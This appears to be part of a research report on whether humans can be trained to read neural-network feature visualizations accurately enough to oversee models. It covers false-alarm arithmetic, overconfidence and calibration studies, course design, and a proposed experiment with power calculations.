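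Fingerprint examiners have a similar problem, because most of the prints in a large database come from the wrong finger. But Thompson, Growns and their colleagues measured examiners' accuracy without varying how often the prints matched, so their results don't show how much the rarity of matches affects accuracy.

The effect is also hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to do this, such as making people answer more slowly or work in pairs. Only short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback helped them find more of the rare targets, and these bursts also produced more false alarms.

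False alarms matter because there are so many harmless units to raise them on. Suppose that a network has 7,000 units and that 1 in 1,000 is of concern, which makes 7. A reader catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. She will find about 6 of the 7, and she will also flag about 700 harmless units. The chance that a flagged unit is really of concern is

$$\frac{h\pi}{h\pi + f(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.999} \approx 0.9\%,$$

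where $h$ is the hit rate, $f$ is the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ is the prevalence.

The number of units and the prevalence in this example are invented, but the reader is fairly good. Her $d'$ is about 2.6, which matches the best-trained group of novices on hip fractures and is about twice the highest average anyone has measured with feature visualizations. The next table lists her between two other readers. The first has the sensitivity of the ten experts in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment and no response bias. The last has the error rates of the 169 fingerprint examiners.

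| Reader | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Units of concern found | Harmless units flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts choosing between photographs | 74% | 26% | 5 | about 1,800 |
| The reader in the example | 90% | 10% | 6 | about 700 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 92.5% | 0.1% | 6 | 7 |

All three find nearly the same number of dangerous units, but they differ in how many false alarms they raise. A flag is about as likely to be right as wrong only at the level of professional fingerprint examiners. The first row is also generous, because those experts were predicting activations, not judging danger. If the rarity of dangerous units made the reader in the example miss 30% of them instead of 10%, she would find about 5.

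People seem prone to see features that are absent. In Chiaburu and colleagues' survey, 6 of the 20 test photographs didn't activate the feature at all, but only 7 of the 16 participants recognised this for all or nearly all of the 6.

The reader in the example is still useful for deciding where to look next, since she has cut 7,000 units to about 700 and kept most of the dangerous ones. If a second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of hers, about 6 dangerous units and 70 harmless ones would remain. But two people who look at the same misleading image will tend to make the same mistake, so the second check should use different evidence, such as photographs that activate the unit only weakly or an experiment that switches the unit off.

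## Does training make people more confident than accurate?

Training can make people more confident than accurate, especially during the first few trials. Feedback after each answer often narrows the gap, but it helps less on hard cases and can leave people too cautious. People also often find explanations of AI systems convincing even when the system is wrong. All of this evidence comes from other tasks, since nobody appears to have tracked people's confidence as they learned to read feature visualizations.

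### Measuring confidence against accuracy

To measure calibration fully, an experimenter has to ask for confidence as a percentage. Suppose that a reader of feature visualizations does 100 two-choice trials and says after each one how likely she is to be right. She uses only three levels of confidence, with these invented results:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
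|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | −10 points |
| 70% | 40 | 26 | 65% | +5 points |
| 90% | 40 | 28 | 70% | +20 points |
| All trials (average 74%) | 100 | 66 | 66% | +8 points |

The simplest measure is average confidence minus average accuracy. A positive number means overconfidence, and hers is 8 points. This average hides part of the problem, because she is too hesitant when she says 50% and much too sure when she says 90%, and the two errors partly cancel. A stricter measure ignores the direction of each gap:

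$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,|c_k - a_k|.$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of answers at confidence level $k$, $N$ is the total number of answers, $c_k$ is the stated confidence and $a_k$ is the accuracy at that level. Her calibration error is $0.2 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 20 = 12$ points.

A reader who rated her confidence at 66% on every trial and got 66% right would score perfectly on both measures, but her ratings would be useless for deciding which answers to check. So it also matters whether people are right more often when they feel surer. In Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's experiment, untrained readers of feature visualizations mostly were not.

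### Trusting one's own reading too much

Sanchez and Dunning (2018), in *Overconfidence among beginners*, had people learn to diagnose invented "zombie diseases" from physical symptoms. The symptoms were helpful but imperfect, so nobody had good reason to be certain, and people found out after every case whether they were right, according to an essay by Dunning quoted in HotAir's *Skeptics say "do your own research." It's not that simple* (2022).

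People started out suitably cautious. After a handful of correct diagnoses, their confidence quickly rose far above their accuracy, which Sanchez and Dunning call a "beginner's bubble". This seems to have happened because people built theories from a few cases and believed them too readily. They had to revise those theories after later mistakes, and their confidence levelled off while their accuracy slowly improved. Then their confidence began to rise again.

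The same thing could happen with feature visualizations. A learner might get three units right by looking for texture, decide that texture is the key, and stay confident until she meets a unit that responds to a curve. If the course ends before then, she leaves at her most overconfident. The bubble formed even though people got feedback on every case, so a few trials with feedback don't prevent it.

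*Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* reports a similar mismatch between confidence and accuracy. In its survey, average confidence was above 50 out of 100 among clinicians who judged 3 of 12 claims about statistics correctly, and reached 80 among those who judged 7 correctly. Random guessing would get about 6 right. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show how anyone's confidence changed with learning.

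Experience doesn't remove overconfidence either. In *Observer Effects and Avian-Call-Count Survey Quality*, Farmer, Leonard and Horn (2012) had volunteers identify birds by their calls in an online survey, using pairs of rare and common species that sound alike. Self-rated experts missed 11% of the common birds, while moderately skilled observers missed 54% of the rare ones. False reports made up 6% of experts' reports of common birds and 22% of moderately skilled observers' reports of rare ones.

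Experts were more likely to falsely report a rare species than a common one. Moderately skilled observers were more likely to falsely report a common species, but they reported so few rare birds that false reports could still make up a large share of them. A reward for correctly detecting rare species made no significant difference. An overseer who knows what a rare fault looks like may similarly be quicker to see one that isn't there.

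Farmer and colleagues also asked observers whether they thought their data contained no errors. More skilled observers were more likely to think so, but about 73% of these beliefs were wrong, regardless of skill. An error-free record is a strict standard, because someone who identifies each bird correctly 95% of the time has only about a 28% chance of getting 25 in a row right. Similarly, an overseer who judges single units well can easily be wrong when she declares a whole network free of faults.

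Doctors' confidence also responds too little to difficulty. Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, cite an experiment in which 118 American internists diagnosed written cases. The internists got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, yet their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. They asked for fewer additional tests when they were more confident, so overconfidence made them less likely to discover their mistakes.

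### When feedback improves calibration

The most encouraging result comes from an experiment on telling AI writing from human writing. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. For each pair, people chose which text was which and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. One group then saw the right answer and their success rate so far, while the other saw no results until the end.

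People with feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people without it. Average confidence was almost the same in both groups (4.2 and 4.3), but feedback changed when people were confident. Without feedback, people made the most mistakes when they rated their confidence 7, and did worse than chance. People with feedback did much better at that level.

Some of the people without feedback were repeatedly wrong, presumably because they followed a mistaken theory. For example, they seem to have expected AI writing to be formal and static, and nothing in the experiment corrected them. Feedback clearly removed a harmful kind of confidence, but it is less clear that it made people good judges of their own answers. Across all confidence levels, surer answers tended to be more accurate in the feedback group, but this tendency wasn't statistically significant ($p = 0.086$).

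*Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023) tested feedback using chest X-rays, which are closer to the images an overseer would read. Medical interns diagnosed 20 X-rays, choosing from five options for each. Some got no feedback, some learned whether each answer was right, and some saw the correct diagnosis with an explanation of how to recognise it. They then diagnosed 10 new X-rays without feedback, and 116 interns finished both parts.

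| Feedback during practice | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 49% | +8 points |
| Right or wrong | 64% | 65% | −1 point |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 64% | 68% | −4 points |

The confidence figures are ratings out of 10 converted to percentages, so a small gap between confidence and accuracy means little in either direction. Interns who had practised with feedback were 16 to 19 points more accurate than those without it, but only about 6 points more confident. In this experiment, training did not make people more confident than accurate.

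Staal and colleagues point out that the improvement may reflect better diagnosis rather than better self-judgement. They also measured how closely interns' confidence tracked their accuracy, using $R^2$, which runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect straight-line relationship). $R^2$ was 0.05 without feedback, 0.12 with simple feedback and 0.19 with explanations. On difficult X-rays, it was 0.02 or less in every group, and interns averaged 40% accuracy and about 54% confidence.

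Feedback on hard cases can even make people less confident when they are right. Kuhn and colleagues had 69 trainee family doctors diagnose 12 difficult written cases, and showed half of the trainees the correct diagnosis after each case. Overall calibration did not differ significantly between the two groups. When their diagnoses were correct, trainees who received feedback rated their confidence at 5.9 out of 9, compared with 6.5 for those who did not. When their diagnoses were wrong, the two groups' ratings were almost the same, at 5.1 and 5.3.

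So feedback lowered the trainees' confidence mainly where it was justified. Repeated mistakes may have made them doubt every answer, much as the new fingerprint trainees became more cautious without becoming more accurate. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

Kuhn and colleagues suggest that the trainees needed to know where their reasoning had gone wrong. But explanations may not be enough, because the interns who saw them for chest X-rays did not judge their own performance any more accurately on the hard ones. Kok, Niehorster and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students’ self-monitoring and learning*, showed some of 78 students a display of their own eye movements as they practised finding nodules in X-rays. The display improved neither their final scores nor their estimates of those scores. *Persistent Miscalibration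 for Low and High Achievers despite Practice Test Feedback* reports that practice tests with feedback did not correct miscalibration in an introductory biology course either.

None of these experiments showed people their own accuracy at each level of confidence, as the invented table does. A course on predicting activations could easily show them this, and it would give instructors a better measure of progress than trainees' own impressions, which are unreliable even on simple questions such as which study schedule works.

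Another safeguard is to let a reader abstain when she is unsure and pass the unit on for a second check. This helps only if her unsure answers are wrong more often than her confident ones. If the reader in the invented table answered only when she felt 90% sure, her accuracy would rise only from 66% to 70%, and she would leave 60 of the 100 trials unanswered. The people who judged texts without feedback would have been less accurate if they had kept only their most confident answers. Readers should therefore get the option to abstain after feedback has shown that they are wrong more often when they are unsure. Staal, Kuhn, Milička and their colleagues all asked for an answer on every case, so their experiments don't show how well people would use that option.

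### Trusting the explanation too much

People can judge their own skill correctly and still believe a misleading explanation. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this with nearly 1,000 people and four kinds of explanation for image classifiers. Two were heatmaps, and the other two matched parts of the image to patches from training photographs, which makes them a little like natural exemplars.

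In one task, people saw a classifier's prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. People found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the other task, they saw four possible predictions for an image, each with an explanation, and tried to pick the correct one. They got about 40% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Kim and colleagues hid the names of the categories and used many photographs of birds, so that people would have to rely on the explanations instead of what they already knew.

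The 60% figure alone doesn't show how much the explanations raised trust, because people might have believed the same predictions without them. The 40% figure corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.5, or roughly 64% correct in a two-choice task, under the assumptions used earlier for the planted faults. Crowd workers did about as well with feature visualizations.

People also valued having explanations, even though they had trouble using them. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 to 10.9% more accurate before they would switch to it. A company could therefore make its system more popular by adding explanations that do little to help people catch errors.

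*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the test for asking people to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which they may understand differently. For the explanations that use image patches, the test also hid the strength of each match and sorted the patches by category, which isn't how many of these classifiers work. These objections make the results less informative about those methods, but they matter less for the simpler finding that people believed many explanations of wrong answers.

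The way a designer draws an explanation can affect whether people accept it. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked people whether a heatmap matched an object in a photograph. Their answers were affected by whether the same map appeared as a plain mask, contour lines or a full range of colours. They were also more willing to accept maps that covered too much than maps that covered too little.

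That habit could mislead an overseer. If a map covers a beagle and some of the grass around it, she may conclude that the classifier has recognised the dog when it is responding to the grass. She could also trust a feature visualization more because it looks more natural, even if it is no more accurate.

Explanations can reduce misplaced trust when people can check them. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) studied a classifier that detects six features that people can name, then bases its decision on them. In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. The features included "time pressure" and "reply request", which anyone can look for.

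People got 76% right without help, 81% when they saw the classifier's answer, and 83% when they also saw the features it had detected. The last two scores did not differ significantly. But on emails that the classifier got wrong, people who saw the features were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. On the emails it got right, both groups must have scored about 87%, so the features didn't just make people distrust the classifier. Each person saw only two emails that the classifier got wrong, and the difference between the groups on those emails was barely significant ($p = 0.047$).

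Across this experiment and a second one with two species of sparrow, with 705 people in total, Bogani and colleagues saw benefits only when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the features, and actively used the system. Feature visualizations usually don't meet the second condition. A reader can check an email for time pressure, but can't tell from a visualization alone whether a unit responds to fur.

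One countermeasure is to let people practise on cases where the system, or the obvious reading of its explanation, is known to be wrong. The evidence for this is mixed. In one experiment that Ford and Keane describe, people trusted an image classifier less as they saw more of its mistakes. But the explanations also made the mistakes look less wrong, even though people still recognised them as mistakes. In another experiment, novices overestimated a system's accuracy despite seeing it fail several times. People who knew the subject paid more attention to errors, but they trusted the system more if they saw its successes first.

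Knowledge of the subject may help more than seeing errors. Ford and Keane also describe an investment task in which an AI assistant sometimes gave faulty advice. Novices who learned why each factor mattered trusted the assistant less and made fewer risky investments, sometimes by going against its advice. A course on feature visualizations could both teach the subject and show errors. For example, it could show the unit that seems to detect dogs' heads, ask for a prediction, and then reveal that the unit responds to fur. Instructors would still have to check that trainees had learned to spot misleading images, not to distrust every image, including the good ones.

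### Treating a certificate as proof of skill

An employer can overestimate a trained person's ability. A course certificate would give the employer a convenient way to show that overseers have the competence the EU's AI Act requires.

A short course can also lead students to claim to know more than they do. Atir and Dunning (2025) found in *Learning More Than You Can Know* that after an introductory finance class, students claimed more familiarity with made-up finance terms than students in a comparison class did. A class on psychology and law had the same effect, and two years later its students still overstated their knowledge.

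Because people choose their classes, Atir and Dunning also ran experiments that randomly assigned participants to a short introduction to GPS or to another topic. Those who learned about GPS claimed more knowledge of made-up GPS terms. They were also more confident about real material the lesson hadn't covered, even after the researchers accounted for their test performance. The lesson made people feel like experts and gave them a rough framework for plausible but wrong interpretations.

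A beginner's course on feature visualizations could easily do the same. Someone who has learned that units respond to textures, shapes and objects can find a plausible meaning in almost any image. An instructor could test for this by mixing images from an untrained network with the real ones, as Atir and Dunning did with made-up terms, and counting how often trainees claim to find meaning in the untrained network's images.

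Confidence can also outlast skill. The novices who practised on mammograms had lost their average gain about a week later, while the students in the psychology and law class still claimed too much after two years. These were different people doing different tasks, but together the results suggest that any certificate should have an expiry date.

People can also pass a short exam by luck. A reader who answers two-choice questions correctly 65% of the time has about a 12% chance of getting at least 16 out of 20 right, and about a 31% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. With 100 questions and the same 80% pass mark, the chance falls to roughly one in a thousand per attempt.

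Employers could also mix cases with known answers into an overseer's ordinary work and keep score. This is better than asking overseers how they did, because the recordings in Farmer and colleagues' survey revealed errors that most confident observers did not know they had made. Farmer and colleagues advise against relying on observers' own opinions of their accuracy. Such scores may also reflect lasting differences between people, since fingerprint trainees who did well on early tests tended to do well later.

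For feature visualizations, the known cases could test whether an overseer can predict activations or find planted faults. She might be more careful if she recognised a case as a test, and planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Her employer could use her score to check whether she had kept the skill the course taught, but not to tell how many unknown faults she was missing.

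## How should a training course be designed and tested?

A course should probably begin with a few minutes of written advice, continue with easy practice, and then introduce units that break the obvious rules. The evidence for each of these choices comes from other kinds of images, so the first course on feature visualizations should be run as an experiment. An experiment with about 56 people per group could detect a gain of four percentage points if the test also covers hundreds of units.

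### Words or practice

Chick sexing is a famous example of a skill that supposedly can't be put into words. Hatcheries separate female chicks from males within hours of hatching, when the most useful visible difference is a pinhead-sized bump inside the vent. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) describes experts who say they often have no idea how they decide.

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, put much of the skill of chick sexing into words. They watched and interviewed a man who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important region in 18 pictures. They noticed that the bump was round in males and pointed or flat in females, and he agreed when they showed him a sketch. They then told novices, on a single page, where to look and which shapes to look for.

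Novices got 60.5% of the pictures right before reading the page of instructions ($d' \approx 0.5$) and 84% after reading it for about a minute ($d' \approx 2.0$). Another group took the test twice without instructions, and their score fell from 59.0% to 54.1%. Five professionals scored 72% on the same pictures. The instructed novices also began to make mistakes on the same pictures as the professionals. Across the 18 pictures, the correlation between the two groups' accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

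This result doesn't show that a minute of reading can replace years of work. The pictures showed rare and difficult types. Professionals sex live chicks with over 98% accuracy, partly because they can squeeze an ambiguous bump and watch its shape change. The novices saw the same 18 pictures in both tests and weren't tested again later. The instructed and uninstructed groups came from different universities, so the comparison wasn't randomised, although their first scores were similar.

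The professional chick sexers said they needed an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and 3.3 years to reach their best. They spent much of the later period learning rare types, and Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of these types would have shortened that period. A course on feature visualizations could include a similar album of units whose images have misled earlier readers.

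The page worked so well because one visible contrast separated the sexes and the novices were already close to the right rule. Most of them took any prominent bump as a sign of a male. Feature visualizations have no such contrast, because every unit is a new category. Written advice could only teach general habits, such as looking for what all nine images have in common, which would correct a reader who sees dogs' heads where the unit responds to fur.

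Nobody knows yet which advice would help. Written notes did not help people grading livers, and the lesson on rare fingerprint details helped only a little. But researchers can test a page of advice in minutes, so it makes sense to try several before building a longer course.

### Easier pictures

Practice can also start with easier material. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2025) used a neural network to choose and alter the pictures that people learned from. The network had been trained to resist misleading changes to an image, and it gives each picture a score for the correct category. People made fewer mistakes on pictures with high scores, so the score can measure how easy a picture is.

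The same network can make a picture easier. Starting from a photograph $x$, the computer looks for a small change $\delta$ that raises the score of the correct category and lowers the scores of the others:

$$x' = x + \arg\max_{\|\delta\| < \epsilon}\left[L_{\text{true}}(x+\delta) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c \neq \text{true}} L_c(x+\delta)\right].$$

Here $L_c$ is the network's score for category $c$, $K$ is the number of categories, and $\epsilon$ limits how much the picture may change. This is close to activation maximization, except that it starts from a photograph instead of noise and stops early. In one moth species, the change enlarged the wing spots that help identify it.

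People learned to recognise four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or two kinds of growth in colon tissue. They did 128 trials with feedback, then 40 without it on new, unaltered pictures. In the full method, the first trials used only the easiest tenth of the pictures, with the strongest alterations. Both kinds of help, the easy pictures and the alterations, faded over the first six of eight blocks. Other groups got only one kind of help, or got the same pictures in shuffled order.

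| Pictures used in training | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% (14.0 min) | 38% (13.5 min) |
| Altered, with the changes fading | 58% (11.8 min) | 45% (13.1 min) |
| Altered, shuffled | 53% (15.1 min) | 39% (13.3 min) |
| Easy ones first | 49% (13.9 min) | 44% (11.5 min) |
| Easy ones first, then shuffled | 58% (12.6 min) | 45% (11.0 min) |
| Altered and easy ones first | 60% (11.1 min) | 47% (10.5 min) |

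The percentages are accuracy in the final test, where guessing would score 25%, and the times are the length of training. Talbot and colleagues report gains of 33 to 72%, which are relative increases in the margin above chance. For moths, that margin rose from about 22 percentage points to 35. Training took 20 to 23% less time across the three tasks, with the same number of trials.

The results from the shuffled groups are the most useful for a course designer, and they only partly support the usual advice to go from easy to hard. Altered pictures helped more when the changes faded over time than in shuffled order. Easier pictures helped at least as much when shuffled, so people seem to have benefited from seeing clearer examples regardless of when they came.

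A course on feature visualizations can easily start with pairs of photographs whose activations differ greatly and gradually narrow the gap. It can also start with readable units, chosen using an automatic score described in *Measuring Per-unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. The score correlates well with how well people read a unit, and researchers have already computed it for more than 70 million units.

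Altering the photographs would be harder. In a separate test with animal pictures, changes made with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people's accuracy, and most networks an overseer inspects will be ordinary. Strong changes also made different benign moles look like the same smooth blob, so a learner who practised on such pictures might form too simple an idea of the category to fit real examples. Everyone took the final test straight after training, so nobody knows how long the advantage lasts.

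### Cases that break the rule

A hard case can be a blurry example of a familiar rule or an exception to it. Order seems to matter more when the hard cases are exceptions, according to Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*. They had 207 people sort cartoon bugs into good and bad. A single feature, such as wing shape, gave the right answer for six of the eight bugs, and the other two were exceptions. Everyone did 240 trials with feedback and saw each bug equally often, but in different orders.

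When exceptions were absent at first and then became more common, 65% of people ended up using both the rule and the exceptions. When the proportion of exceptions stayed constant, 44% did. When exceptions were common at first and then disappeared, 19% did, and 57% ended up using just the simple rule.

The "unlearning" in the title is desirable, since it means escaping an over-simple rule that people adopt early and find hard to drop. But the reverse order seemed to undo learning, since people who had seen many exceptions early on were bad at them by the end. Some of this may be due to a lack of recent practice. When Rubruck and colleagues trained neural networks on the same sequences and then gave them all an extra block with the same mixture, the harm from the reverse order vanished, while part of the benefit from the simple-first order remained. They did not run this check on people.

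In a second experiment, 1,027 people first practised a different sorting task. Starting simple raised the share who mastered the exceptions from 42% to 79% among people whose first task had a one-feature rule, and from 51% to 73% among those whose first task required two features. So a simple-first order helps more when people are already used to looking for one-feature rules.

Readers of feature visualizations start out assuming that a unit responds to the main object in a photograph. A course could begin with units for which this is true, then add more and more units that respond to a texture or a background. By the last session, perhaps half of the units should be exceptions. This design is extrapolated from an experiment with eight cartoon bugs, which tested people on the same bugs they had practised with.

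### The experiment

A fair test should use the conditions in which training is most likely to work. One suitable network is the version of the image classifier ResNet-50 trained to resist misleading changes to images, since untrained people read its visualizations better than the ordinary version's. If people can't learn to read this network, there is less reason to expect they could learn to read others.

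Experimenters would randomly assign people without machine learning experience to three groups. The first would train with feature visualizations, the second would do the same trials with natural exemplars, and the third would take the tests without any training. The exemplar group would show how much people gain just from getting used to the task and to what units typically respond to, and the untrained group would show how much they gain from repeated testing.

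1. Everyone takes a pre-test of 100 two-choice trials with feature visualizations and 50 with no reference images, without feedback. They state their confidence in each answer as a percentage.
2. The two training groups read a page of advice and do 1,200 trials, spread over six days. After each answer, they see which photograph activated the unit more, and by how much. The trials mix similar units, and some contain two photographs that both leave the unit inactive. Once a day, people see how often they were right at each level of confidence.
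3. The day after the last session, everyone takes the main test. It has 100 trials at each transfer distance: new images for practised units, new units in the same layer, another layer, another network, and images made by another method. It also repeats the trials without reference images.
4. A further 200 trials show natural exemplars, half of them with the feature visualization added.
5. Everyone looks for known faults.
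6. Two months later, everyone repeats the tests with units they have not seen before.

The training uses only existing techniques. For example, in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), 280 online workers gave 28,000 responses about a network that answers questions about pictures, and learned after each response what the network had done. The 1,200 trials are close in number to the 1,280 hips that the best-trained novices saw. A fixed number of trials keeps the groups comparable, although an adaptive module might be better for a finished course.

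If performance also rises on the trials without reference images, the experimenters should subtract that rise from the main result, since it could come from shortcuts, such as learning that busy photographs tend to activate more units.

For the fault test, researchers would plant 40 faults and show people visualizations for the 40 faulty labels and 40 sound ones. People would say whether each label had a fault and, if so, name the trigger. Including sound labels lets researchers calculate both $d'$ and response bias, which they can't do with a list of possible triggers. A second round with far fewer faults would show how often people miss faults when they are rare. The faults should include textures as well as objects, because every method failed on textures in the earlier search for planted faults.

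Measuring calibration takes more answers than measuring accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated reader gives 20 answers at each of five confidence levels from 50% to 90%, her accuracy at each level will typically differ from her stated confidence by about 8 points through chance alone. An individual score from 100 trials would therefore be a poor measure of calibration, and experimenters should pool the answers within each group before calculating the calibration error.

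### How many people, and how many units

The main comparison is between the group trained on feature visualizations and the untrained group, on new units in the same layer. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = s^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{m}.$$

$\Delta$ is the smallest difference the experiment should detect. The value 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The variance $\sigma^2$ includes both differences in people's true ability, which have standard deviation $s$, and chance variation in each person's score, which depends on their accuracy $p$ and number of trials $m$.

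If $s = 0.06$, $p = 0.72$ and $m = 100$, then $\sigma^2 = 0.0036 + 0.0020 = 0.0056$, so scores have a standard deviation of about 7.5 percentage points. Detecting a rise from 72% to 80% requires 14 people in each group. Detecting a rise of 4 points requires 56 in each, because halving the difference quadruples the number needed.

The 8-point rise is a gain of about 0.37 in sensitivity ($d'$), and the 4-point rise is a gain of about 0.17. The fingerprint lesson of about five minutes raised novices' $d'$ by 0.2, so the experiment should be able to detect the smaller gain.

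These numbers hold only if the trials are independent, scores follow a bell curve, the untrained group stays at 72%, and nobody drops out. The 6-point spread between people is a guess, and training might widen it if some people learn a lot and others learn nothing.

| Design, for a rise of 4 points | People per group |
|---|---|
| As above | 56 |
| Spread of 10 points between people instead of 6 | 118 |
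| Two main comparisons, each tested at the 2.5% level | 67 |
| Scores adjusted for the pre-test | 33 |

The last row is the best case. It assumes that training raises everyone's ability by the same amount, so the pre-test predicts the final score as well as chance variation allows.

The formula also treats the units in the test as the only ones of interest, whereas an overseer needs a skill that works on units in general. Both groups see the same units, so differences in difficulty cancel out. But training may help with some units more than others. If the benefit has a standard deviation $\tau$ between units, and the test uses $U$ of them, the variance of the measured gain is

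$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\tau^2}{U}.$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 10 points, which is another guess. With 56 people per group and only 20 units, the chance of detecting a 4-point gain falls from 80% to about 33%. With 100 units it is 64%, and with 400 it is 76%. Even an unlimited number of people would raise the chance to only about 43% with 20 units.

Using 400 units need not make the test longer. Each person could see 100 of them, as long as someone in each of the other groups sees the same 100. A layer of about 1,000 units would leave 400 for training and 200 for the delayed test. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel calculated that, under stricter statistical standards, detecting a 10-point difference between two networks would take at least 86 units from each, with 30 answers per unit.

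Ninety people per group would be reasonable for two main comparisons, allowing for dropouts. A quarter of the students learning to identify birds left the study because they failed to learn the first species. An experiment meant to guide employers should keep such people in, because excluding them would overstate what a typical employee can learn.

Paying participants would cost about $24,000, so money is not the main obstacle. In the covering test, Zimmermann and colleagues found that people took about 4 to 9 seconds per trial. If a test trial takes 8 seconds and a training trial 10, the whole experiment would need about 1,600 hours of participants' time. The cost assumes pay of $15 an hour, the rate that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel aimed for. They estimated a similar cost, $25,000, for measuring once how well people read every unit in GoogLeNet.

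### A cheaper first step

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel rejected 10,570 responses only because they came from repeat workers. These responses, equal to about 264 full sessions of 40 responses each, may already contain some evidence about practice.

The responses can show practice effects only if an analyst can tell which ones came from the same person. The public description of the dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), lists a choice, confidence rating and reaction time for each response, but doesn't mention a worker identifier. Rejected and accepted responses are in separate files, so an analyst might also need to match people across them. Some of the repeat sessions may be missing, since version 1.0 contains just over 120,000 responses and the paper reports 133,310. Anyone can download the files to check, or ask the researchers for anonymous identifiers. Nobody appears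 to have published an analysis of practice effects in these data.

If the responses can be linked, an analyst can compare each answer from a returning worker with the usual score among the about 30 first-time workers who judged the same unit. This removes the effect of some units being easier than others. The analyst can then test whether people beat the usual score by more in their second session than in their first.

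If the 264 sessions came from 132 people who each took part twice, with the same kind of reference images both times, the average change would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, small enough to detect an improvement of 2.6 points. The real data are bound to be messier, because some workers probably saw photographs in one session and synthetic images in the other, and people who choose to return may be unusually good at the task.

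If the files record the order of the trials, the accepted responses could also show whether people improved with practice. For feature visualizations, these responses come from 441 people, 63 for each of seven networks. Comparing people's first 20 trials with their last 20 could detect a rise of about 2 points. Forty trials is very little practice, so flat scores would not rule out learning over six days. A clear rise would be a good reason to fund the full experiment.

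### What would count against training

The experimenters should decide in advance which results would count as failure. The clearest failure would be little or no gain on new units after 1,200 trials with correct feedback. To establish this, the 95% confidence interval should exclude a gain of 4 points; missing statistical significance would not be enough. With 56 people per group and 400 units, the interval would extend about 3 points either way, so a measured gain of 1 point or less would be good evidence that this kind of course doesn't work.

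It would also count against training if people improved only on the units they had practised, or if the gain was gone two months later and short refresher sessions didn't bring it back. If the group trained on natural exemplars did just as well on the tests with feature visualizations, people would have learned the task without learning to read the visualizations.

A clear success on the two-choice test might still have little practical value. Trained readers who scored 80% would do worse than untrained people with natural exemplars, who scored 91%. The experiment therefore includes trials with natural exemplars alone and trials with the visualization added. If trained readers do no better with both than with exemplars alone, an employer could skip the course and provide photographs instead.

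The fault test matters most for oversight. Trained readers should have a higher $d'$ than untrained ones, and they should not be more confident than their accuracy justifies. The course has failed if they only flag more labels, with the same $d'$. If they predict activations better but find no more faults, they have learned only a laboratory task and should not be certified as overseers on that basis.

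## Would better images, selected readers or automated readers do more than training?

Better images would probably help more than a few minutes of training, and selecting people who are naturally good at visual comparison might too. Automated readers can cover far more units than people can, but someone has to catch their mistakes. Training may therefore make most sense for a small number of people who check automated readers. These comparisons are rough, because no experiment has tested the options side by side.

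### Better images

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading to fine ripples. Each wave has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its light and dark bands fall). The standard method of Olah and colleagues lets the computer change both. On large modern networks, the resulting images have far more energy in fine ripples than photographs do, and people can't make them out.

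MACO, the method that *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* introduced in 2023, fixes every magnitude at its average across a large set of photographs. The computer changes only the phases, which matter more for recognising objects:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\right].$$

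Here $r$ stands for the fixed magnitudes and $\varphi$ for the phases. $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, $\tau$ crops it at random and adds noise, $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ averages over these random changes, and $a$ is the unit's activation. The formula has no penalty for illegibility, so researchers don't have to choose a $\lambda$.

The experimenters recruited 191 people for a version of the covering test. One group saw standard images, two saw MACO images (one with a mask that hid unimportant areas, one without), and one saw no images. In a pilot, people without images had scored 83%, because one of the squares often covered only background. For the main experiment, the experimenters therefore put that square on another object or on another part of the same object.

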